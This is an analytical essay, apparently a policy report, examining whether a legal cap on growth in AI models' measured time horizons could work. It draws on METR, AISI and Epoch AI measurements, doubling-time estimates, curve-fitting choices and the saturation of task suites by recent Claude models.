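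A model can also improve without a new release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small company networks. It completed the harder range in three of ten attempts. A rule that compared only the first version of each named model would have missed this improvement.

Cyber ranges don't count towards AISI's horizons, so a large advance on them might not show up in the ratio. On 1 December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest range AISI has built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. Such a result may be more alarming than a long horizon, but an evaluator can't calculate a ratio from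 it.

### The 70-day doubling on SWE-bench Verified

Horizons can also seem to grow at different rates within a single domain. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, an estimate based on only six models. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 143 days.

The researchers suspect that the growth looks fast largely because the annotators underestimated how long easy issues take, which shortens the weaker models' horizons.

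A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the entire difference. The annotators' times for the easy and hard issues differed by a factor of 31, but contractors' times differed by a factor of only four. If the true length of an issue is c · t^a, where t is the annotators' estimate, then:

a = ln 4 / ln 31 ≈ 0.40

Correcting the lengths multiplies the growth in the logarithm of the horizon by a, so it divides the doubling time by a. The doubling time rises from 70 days to about 170, longer than the 143 days on METR's tasks. The corrected figure is very uncertain because it is based on six timed issues, but it shows that a regulator can't treat 70 days as the doubling time for real software work.

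### Two models a year apart

Suppose two models, released on 1 February 2025 and 1 February 2026, are both exactly on trend. If the horizon in a domain doubles every D months, the later model's horizon is 2^(12/D) times the earlier model's. A cap of 4 on this ratio therefore allows growth in any domain where the horizon takes at least six months to double. The table applies each domain's trend to this year, although the measurements cover different periods.

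| Domain and measurement | Doubling time | Ratio after a year | Under a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, as measured | about 70 days | 37 | over |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the rough correction | about 170 days | 4.3 | over |
| METR's software tasks, models from 2024 | 143 days | 5.9 | over |
| METR's software tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 | within |
| Cyber attack, five benchmarks, July 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 | over |
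| Cyber attack, UK government tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 | within |
| Cyber attack, UK government tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 | over |
| Cyber attack, Lyptus tasks, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 | within |
| Cyber attack, Lyptus tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 | over |

Time horizons in both software and cyber attack grow faster than the cap in some estimates and slower in others, depending on the tasks and, most of all, the period. All the cyber trends that start in 2024 or later exceed the cap except AISI's first estimate, which AISI revised within three months. When AISI recalculated its later estimate leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a yearly ratio between 5.3 and 7.6, so the estimate exceeded the cap whichever model was left out.

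Horizon growth in mathematics and computer use would also exceed the cap if it were as fast as recent growth in software, no matter how short computer-use horizons still were.

### Work that a computer can't score

A program can check the answers in all these benchmarks, which isn't true of many jobs. Real work often has vague goals and no quick way to tell whether a solution is right. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". A task got a point for each one that applied, such as a need for real-time coordination, a penalty for irreversible mistakes, or no way to check an answer before submitting it.

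The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, and each extra point reduced the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

That would lower horizons considerably but have little effect on the ratio between two models. For a task at a model's 50% horizon, losing 8 percentage points reduces the odds of success from 1 to about 0.72. On METR's curve, the horizon then becomes:

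h · 0.72^(1/β)

Given the slopes calculated earlier, one extra point of messiness would cut o3's horizon from 92 minutes to about 64 and GPT-5's from 137 to about 91. Both horizons shrink by roughly a third, so their ratio falls only from 1.5 to 1.4.

Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. But no task in the suite scored above 8 points for messiness, so it is unclear whether progress is equally fast on the messiest work. The researchers also chose properties they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, so later models may struggle with different ones.

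Messiness can even affect people more than models. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names, and stopped telling the searcher which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate went up from 34% to 50%. The messier version made o1 search more widely, whereas with the original instructions it had often searched for the report's exact name, found nothing because the file was named slightly differently, and guessed.

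Automatic scoring can also pass work that isn't usable as it stands. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review of code that AI agents wrote for real open-source projects. METR reports that reviewers examined 15 of the agents' contributions by hand and could have accepted none of them without changes. Even the code that passed all the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average. It often worked as intended but had problems with formatting, test coverage or general quality. A summary of the update warns that the study covered only 18 tasks from two projects and that the exact figures deserve little weight.

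A cap based on human judgment would be hard to apply to results like these. If reviewers reject everything the old model produces, it has no measurable horizon, and the ratio is infinite for the first successor to get anything accepted. An evaluator could instead measure the minutes of repair each result needs, but that would no longer be a time horizon. Those agents date from early 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

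Human scoring need not be very slow. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to issues in METR's own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt. At that rate, a thousand attempts would take about 58 hours, though longer tasks would presumably take longer to grade. Graders' unfamiliarity with the code was a bigger problem than speed. Maintainers' scores had a correlation of around 0.9 with each other, but contractors' scores had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6. A regulator would therefore need graders who knew each project.

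### Choosing what to cap

A drafter could apply the cap to whichever domain grew fastest, to an average of several domains, or only to domains linked to a named danger. This table compares these options for three invented models under a cap of 2, with horizons measured in software, mathematics, science questions, video questions, computer use and cyber attack. The average is the geometric mean of the six ratios.

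| New model | Fastest domain | Average | Cyber attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees screens far better: 40 in computer use, 1.2 in the rest | 40, blocked | 2.2, blocked | 1.2, allowed |
| Much better at hacking: 10 in cyber attack, 1.3 in the rest | 10, blocked | 1.8, allowed | 10, blocked |
| Better at almost everything: 1.8 in cyber attack, 2.2 in the rest | 2.2, blocked | 2.1, blocked | 1.8, allowed |

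Capping the fastest-growing domain is the most cautious choice, because it doesn't require predicting where a dangerous jump will happen. But it would also block the first model, whose main improvement is that it reads screens properly, and measurement errors would block many others. With the errors assumed earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a model whose true ratio is 1.5 has an 11% chance of measuring above 2 in any one domain. If the errors in the six domains are independent, the chance that at least one measures above 2 is about 50%. Each added domain would raise this chance, and a single benchmark with inaccurate task times, such as SWE-bench Verified, could decide the result.

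An average across domains is much less noisy. Under the same assumptions, a model with a true ratio of 1.5 in every domain would have about a one in a thousand chance of averaging above 2. The average also comes closer to measuring general progress, which is what people need time to adapt to.

With an average across domains, modest growth elsewhere can hide a jump in one dangerous skill, as it does for the second model. The type of average also matters, since the ordinary mean of that model's six ratios is 2.75, which would block it. Drafters would also have to choose the domains and their weights, and adding a few where horizons grow slowly, such as driving, would loosen the cap for everybody.

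A cap on named dangers restrains only the abilities that worry people. It also needs fewer tests, and AISI already runs them for cyber attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows why a separate measure is useful. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the same lead applied to horizons that double every 4.7 months, the model's horizon would be 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts.

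Even "cyber attack" may be too broad a domain. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting known software flaws, but its improvement at finding flaws was less clear because earlier models could already do that well. A cap on exploiting flaws might therefore have blocked the model when a cap on finding them might not have.

Blocking Mythos Preview would have harmed defenders too. Companies used it to look for flaws in their own software, and 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI cautions that heavy spending on the search may account for much of the increase. A law could reduce this harm by letting defenders use a model before its general release, if the company could keep everyone else out.

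A cyber cap might also limit ordinary programming more than its drafters intended. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time is close to the 4.2 months it calculates for METR's software tasks, and the two kinds of work share many skills. Developers may find it hard to improve a model's programming without also making it better at attacks. For other dangers, such as biological weapons, a regulator would first need a set of timed tasks rather than relying on software horizons, since Kwa and colleagues expect horizons in computational biology to be different.

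To prevent a specific kind of harm, capping the relevant domain makes the most sense, because the other two designs either miss large jumps in that domain or block models for unrelated reasons. A domain cap still requires someone to identify the danger in advance. Adding a looser cap on the average could help by stopping a model that improved very quickly at everything, but a sudden jump in a skill nobody had thought to test would pass both caps.

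## The October 2026 re-estimate: whether equal ratios are equal steps

A ratio cap treats equal ratios as equal steps, which is right only if tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. On average, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while tasks that take 5 hours were much harder.

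### Letting the line bend

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is each model's ability, and all the models share the slope β and the function f. If f were a straight line, this would be almost the same as METR's formula. The re-estimate instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and fitted its shape to the data. The only restriction on the curve's direction was that longer tasks could not be easier on average.

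METR had suggested a spline in its January note, but an earlier attempt with a separate spline for each model predicted results no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline did better because all the models share it.

The fuller version uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. An exam board can use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is, because a question that only the best students answer correctly must be hard. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Two ten-minute tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and f gives only the average difficulty for that length.

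This version also gives less weight to repeated runs, because they add little information. In 83% of cases, a model's runs of one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of curve would predict if the runs were independent.

The researchers compared the methods by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both spline versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve.

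### What the flat stretch does to a cap

The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. To see how this affects a cap, suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds a fifth of a unit. These numbers are invented, but the curve's shape resembles the study's. The last column assumes a slope of 0.9, close to o3's.

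| Old and new horizon | Ratio | Added difficulty | Old model's success rate at the new horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 minutes | 2 | 0.2 units | 47% |
| 3 and 30 minutes | 10 | 0.7 units | 40% |
| 30 minutes and 1 hour | 2 | 1 unit | 35% |
| 30 minutes and 5 hours | 10 | 3.3 units | 11% |

A model with a 3-minute horizon would complete 40% of 30-minute tasks, so its successor would need only 10 more percentage points on those tasks to reach a 30-minute horizon. A model with a 30-minute horizon would complete 11% of 5-hour tasks, and its successor would have to raise that to 50% to reach a 5-hour horizon.

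Under a cap of 2 every six months, each of these tenfold jumps would take developers two years. A cap of one unit of difficulty every six months would allow the first jump in a single step, because a model with a 3-minute horizon could be followed by one with a 38-minute horizon. The second jump would still take two years.

The best models' 50% horizons passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so the flat stretch no longer affects a cap on 50% horizons. It still affects a cap on 80% horizons, which were 20 minutes for o3 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite. In the invented example, raising a model's success rate on 28-minute tasks from about 75% to 80% would increase its 80% horizon from 5 minutes to 28. A growth cap of 3x on the 80% horizon would block that small improvement.

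Other kinds of work may have much longer flat stretches. Nguyen and Fithian cite evidence that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success on questions about videos, and across a broad range of paid work. In such domains, a slight improvement in a model could multiply its horizon many times over.

### Capping ability instead of time

A drafter could avoid the problem by capping the increase in ability itself. In the example, one more unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by about 1.9. A success rate of 10% becomes 17%, 50% becomes 65%, and 90% becomes 94%. The rule could therefore cap a new model's odds of success on a task of given difficulty at 1.9 times the old model's.

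This would also save money, because estimating ability doesn't require timing people on the tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of AI progress, combines many benchmarks in a similar way, without human times.

But most people would find a unit of fitted difficulty harder to picture than a two-hour task. The units have no natural size or zero point, so a drafter would have to define them by reference to particular tasks or models. The method also estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so adding new models or tasks can change the gap between two older models even if nobody reruns either. A developer couldn't calculate in advance whether a model would pass, and both sides could argue about statistical choices such as how far the spline may bend.

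METR's published horizons may already track ability closely. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates into minutes, the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons for the leading models (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizons matched the rescaled estimates less closely. METR fits a straight line that doesn't account for the flat stretch, and each model's estimate depends on its results across the whole suite. As a result, METR's horizons track ability more closely than they track the length of task that a model completes half the time.

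A cap of 2 on the ratio of METR's figures is therefore already close to a cap on gains in ability. If METR adopted the more accurate horizons, the cap would limit those gains less evenly, because a small gain in ability could greatly lengthen a model's horizon across the flat stretch. A drafter who wanted equal steps would do better to keep the present method and call the result a capability score. Nguyen and Fithian similarly say that if f bends, METR's estimates may still be valuable, but they aren't time horizons.

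### Whether any scale has equal intervals

A wider objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. In an exam, for example, going from 40% to 50% may be easier than going from 80% to 90%. Item-response theory doesn't remove this problem. Its formula makes units equal in terms of the odds of success, but a different formula could fit the results about as well while stretching some parts of the scale. Even a perfect scale for METR's tasks might be uneven for the abilities people care about.

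The size of the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the scale used. Cotra puts their horizons at about 5 and 12 hours. That increase is larger in hours than all the progress before it, but it is about 1.3 of the 14 doublings since GPT-2. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If task lengths were evenly spread across those doublings, each doubling would correspond to about 6% of the tasks, and the step between the two models to about 8%.

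A reasonable argument for counting doublings is that human time may rise exponentially with difficulty, since a slightly harder problem can take a person many times as long. If it does, steady improvement in AI would appear as exponential growth in horizons, and equal ratios would be roughly equal steps. The flat stretch shows that equal ratios can be unequal steps over part of the range.

A cap on steps has to distinguish large steps from small ones, as well as put models in the right order. Drink-driving laws need only the right order because they set a fixed limit, so they work even though nobody has shown that each extra unit of alcohol in the blood impairs a driver equally. The direction of error therefore matters more for a cap on steps than for a fixed limit, though a defender of the cap could argue that a consistent order and a known direction of error are enough.

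Between 2 and 30 minutes, a cap on accurate horizons would clearly be too strict, which causes delay but doesn't allow a large jump. Where difficulty rises steeply with length, the cap would be too loose, because a new model could be much better at every task before its horizon doubled. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve of difficulty against length could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. Evaluators could check by plotting the fitted difficulty of new tasks against their length, but until models had begun to succeed at some of those tasks, nobody would know whether the cap was too strict or too loose.

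### Horizons without a limit

An AI system that can do a one-year project may need little extra skill to do a two-year project, and even less to go from ten years to twenty. If the curve became flat for all very long tasks, a system whose ability exceeded the level at which it flattened would have an infinite 50% horizon. A ratio cap would block that system even if its gain in ability was ordinary. A cap on ability would avoid this problem, because the gain in ability would still be finite.

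To see how a cap would work during such faster-than-exponential growth, suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the latest measured pace, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months in total.

| Period | Growth in the horizon without a cap |
|---|---|
| Months 0–6 | 3.3-fold |
| Months 6–12 | 4.3-fold |
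| Months 12–18 | 6.6-fold |
| Months 18–24 | 14-fold |
| Months 24–30 | 96-fold |
| Months 30–36 | unlimited |

A cap of 2 every six months would be somewhat strict at the start of this period and would stop nearly all progress by the end.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, a LessWrong post, argues that the idea that superintelligence would have an infinite horizon is weak evidence for superexponential growth, because the argument assumes that current methods lead to superintelligence. A superintelligent system could also have a very long but finite horizon, such as a million years.

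The same post takes more seriously the idea that each increase in a task's length adds less difficulty than the last. Employers assume something similar when they hire people for years after a one-week trial. However, AI models can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, so success at short tasks predicts less about longer work for AI than for people. The post still considers faster-than-exponential growth plausible, especially in AI research, where projects seldom last much more than a year and may be easier to split up.

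Random mistakes could also keep horizons finite. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes tasks that are long because they are hard from tasks that are long because they have many steps. More skill can solve the first kind, but in the second, as in Ord's constant-hazard model, a fixed chance of an error that the AI can't repair keeps the horizon finite. If that chance were 0.1% per hour of human work, the 50% horizon would be about 690 hours, or four working months. Halving the chance would double the horizon, so a ratio cap would still be meaningful. The argument is weaker for tasks that allow some mistakes, such as writing a program that has to pass only 80% of its tests.

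Small differences in these assumptions have large effects on forecasts. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to the same post, changing it from 0.92 to 1, the value at which every doubling is equally hard, moved the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

The group has since looked for alternatives, and now also uses the speedup that AI gives programmers and AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for a company to prefer losing its human programmers to losing its AI tools. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026),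 Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### The case for an S-curve

Horizons could also stop growing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. This one was steepest on 6 June 2025, so if the curve is right, growth had already begun to slow when the paper came out in February 2026.

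The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They measured errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. On their measure, predicting one minute for GPT-2 instead of 2.4 seconds counts as a smaller error than being two minutes out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though the GPT-2 prediction is 25 times too high. The result therefore depends mostly on a few recent models.

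They also tried a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The basic-abilities curve was steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves, whose steepest points are spread out in time, can keep growing rapidly until it passes the last of those points. They thought exponential progress would end unless another breakthrough followed reasoning. They presented this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

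### What later models show

The simple S-curve has already failed, because newer models have exceeded the maximum it implies. Such a curve is at half its maximum where it is steepest, which here is around June 2025. The best models released around then, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the maximum would be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, reached 4.8 hours in November 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the lower end of Cotra's interval is 5.3 hours.

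The two-part model allowed growth to continue for longer, and its forecast diverged from METR's only around July 2026. But there was no sign of a plateau that November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The old 207-day trend, extended for a year from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have given only about 10 hours. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a new task suite. Growth could still level off later, which would make a ratio cap unnecessary but harmless, because developers would no longer reach it.

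Evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is mixed. According to a reply to tdko's post about GPT-5, the faster-than-exponential forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons.

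Doubling times have become shorter since 2019, but a single change of pace would explain this just as well as continuous acceleration would. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues found that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. In January, METR had estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Its November estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two estimates come from different suites, but they don't suggest that each doubling is faster than the last.

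AI's contribution to AI research could change that, whatever the shape of the difficulty curve. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters calculated that the AI-driven speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario if METR is right to attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In August they had judged overall progress to be 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

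A regulator would need to know why horizons were growing faster. If the reason was that very long tasks were barely harder than long ones, success rates on existing tasks would rise only a little, but if AI was speeding up research, they should rise quickly too. Evaluators could tell the two apart by reporting the change in the odds of success alongside the horizon ratio, if the suite still contained enough tasks that the older model often failed.

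## Claude Opus 4.6 and after: models that outgrow the task suite

By early 2026, METR's suite was running short of tasks that the best models often failed. On 20 February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Eleven days later, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A ratio cap requires a time horizon for the new model, but METR soon began basing its assessments of Anthropic's strongest models on other evidence.

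### The correction of March 2026

The curve fit is supposed to choose the h and β that make a model's successes and failures most probable. Until 3 March, according to METR's note on its modelling choices, the software instead looked for the highest value of:

10 · L − β²

Here L measures how well the curve fits the results, and β² penalises steep curves. Analysts often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a fit from becoming extreme when there is little data. METR saw no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero here, and the penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

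A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 18.7 hours if the curve's slope is 0.9, and 22.6 hours if the slope is 0.8. For a weak model that completes 20% of four-minute tasks, the same change of slope lowers the 50% horizon from 51 seconds to 42. The ratio between the two horizons grows by almost half, although both models' success rates on these tasks are unchanged.

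When both models are strong, much of the error cancels in their ratio. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio to Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.7 before the correction and about 2.4 after it. Still, a cap of 2.5 would have blocked Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and allowed it on 3 March.

The uncertainty in the new model's horizon matters more than the correction. Cotra gives a corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was exactly five hours, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 13. However, some of the error is common to both models. With the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the range narrows to roughly 1.1 to 5.4, though the upper end is probably too low because the uncertainty is greater above the estimate than below it.

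With errors that large, a regulator who had to prove that a model broke a cap of 2 could block it only if its measured ratio exceeded about 4.5. A developer who had to prove compliance would need a measured ratio below about 0.9, so the new model's measured time horizon would have to be shorter than the old one's.

### Too few failures to fit a curve

A 50% horizon is best measured when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. TH1.1 has few tasks longer than Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, and none longer than 30 hours. According to Cotra, it has 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

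To see how the evidence runs out, suppose a suite has 31 tasks that each take people 16 hours, and every model's curve has a slope of 0.9. The table shows how a model's results change each time its horizon doubles.

| Horizon before and after | Success rate before and after | Extra tasks completed, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 32 hours | 50% and 65% | about 5 |
| 32 and 64 hours | 65% and 78% | about 4 |
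| 64 and 128 hours | 78% and 87% | about 3 |
| 128 and 256 hours | 87% and 92% | about 2 |

The ratio is 2 in every row, but by the last row a doubling is a difference of only about two tasks. A couple of faulty tasks could therefore decide whether a model passed. If two of the 31 were impossible, a perfect model would complete 29 and get a horizon of about 310 hours.

When long tasks provide so little information, short ones can have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizon. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Despite the better results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the logistic curve, which pushes the 50% point further out. Without them, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to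 over two hours.

If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at five hours, its successor's ratio would fall from 2.4 to 1.8. So a developer could in principle get a model under a cap of 2 by making it *more* dependable at easy work. The same change to Claude Opus 4.5's results would probably also lower its horizon, undoing some of this effect.

Other types of curve are less sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. METR tried several and found that the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and by less for most other models. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A drafter might also prefer this curve because it keeps the ratio between two models' horizons the same at every success rate. But the rule would have to name the curve before anyone saw the results, because a factor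 of 1.5 is enough to move many models across a cap.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour warning

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published horizons, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

The limit on what the suite can measure becomes a problem for a cap well before any model reaches that limit. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference model, a cap of 2 would permit a horizon of up to 24 hours. The suite could reliably confirm a horizon only up to 16 hours, a third more than Claude Opus 4.6's, so it could not distinguish models that comply with the cap from models that exceed it. In general, a suite that is reliable up to c hours can be used to enforce a cap of k only while the reference model's horizon is below c / k, which is eight hours for TH1.1 and a cap of 2. METR released TH1.1 in late January and measured a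 model above eight hours in February.

An older reference model would have kept the cap usable for longer. Seven months before METR added Mythos Preview, the best model was GPT-5, with a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1, so a cap of 2 would have set the limit at about seven hours. Evaluators could have found a breach even if they knew only that a new model's horizon was above 16 hours, because that is at least 4.5 times GPT-5's. By September, though, Claude Opus 4.6 would have become the reference model under the same rule, and the limit would again have been 24 hours.

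Another option is to predict a model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. Donahue (2026) did this in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* in April, before METR had published a figure for Mythos Preview. He combined other benchmark results into a single capability score and compared it with METR's horizons for 19 models. For the 14 most recent, which reason step by step before answering, the two matched closely (R² = 0.977). He predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which would be 1.3 times Claude Opus 4.6's and well within a cap of 2.

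This method doesn't need long tasks, but it assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and horizons stays the same for stronger models. Testing that assumption would require reliable horizons for those models, which are not available. A prediction could be useful as an early warning but would be a weak basis for blocking a release.

### Judging Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR could not establish an upper limit and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so. It described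 the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

A regulator who turned that description into a ratio would be assuming that the new model followed the trend, although the purpose of a cap is to catch models that don't. Under that assumption, a doubling time of 3.6 to 4.3 months gives a ratio of 1.4 to 1.5 for two models released two months apart.

METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities, and made an employee available for an interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. One test, Sunlight, has the model do open-ended research and write a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

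The speedrun mattered more in the next assessment. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", another recent Claude model, "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on the model's strong speedrun result and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

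An optimisation task is useful for comparing strong models because it has no pass mark, so evaluators can see which model did better even when both succeed. But the size of the improvement depends on how they express the score. Suppose training takes 100 minutes, and the old model cuts that by 20% and the new one by 40%. The new model's reduction is twice as large, but its version takes 60 minutes instead of 80, so it is only a third faster. Neither number is a ratio of time horizons, and a drafter who wanted to use them would need a separate limit for the task.

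A law would also have to deal with the developer's role in the evidence. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, although METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final versions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". That is a legitimate concern, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But if a regulator blocked or approved a model based on redacted evidence, rivals and the public could not check the decision. METR also found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it might disagree about the size of a step between models.

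### TH2 and the 27-hour models

METR's next suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

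Horizons measured on TH2 are hard to compare with those measured on TH1.1. Dividing 27 hours by Claude Opus 4.6's 12 gives a ratio of only 2.25 for about nine months of progress, while a doubling time of 3.6 months implies a ratio of about 5.7. If the 27-hour model was on trend, a model from nine months earlier would have a horizon of a little under five hours on TH2, far below the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been ahead of the trend, or TH2 may produce shorter horizons for the same models. Either way, a regulator who compared figures across the two suites could approve a step more than twice as large as it looked.

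Cotra's forecasts show how much the choice of task suite matters. In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, she called this much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon on tasks like METR's would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The 27 hours on TH2 is close to her first forecast and far below her second. The second could still be right, because she was thinking of tasks like those in TH1.1.

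### Work that needs judgment

METR also tested skills that matter for AI research but are hard to score automatically. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

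One likely reason is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. For example, a researcher who chooses a new direction for a project may not know for months whether it was a good choice.

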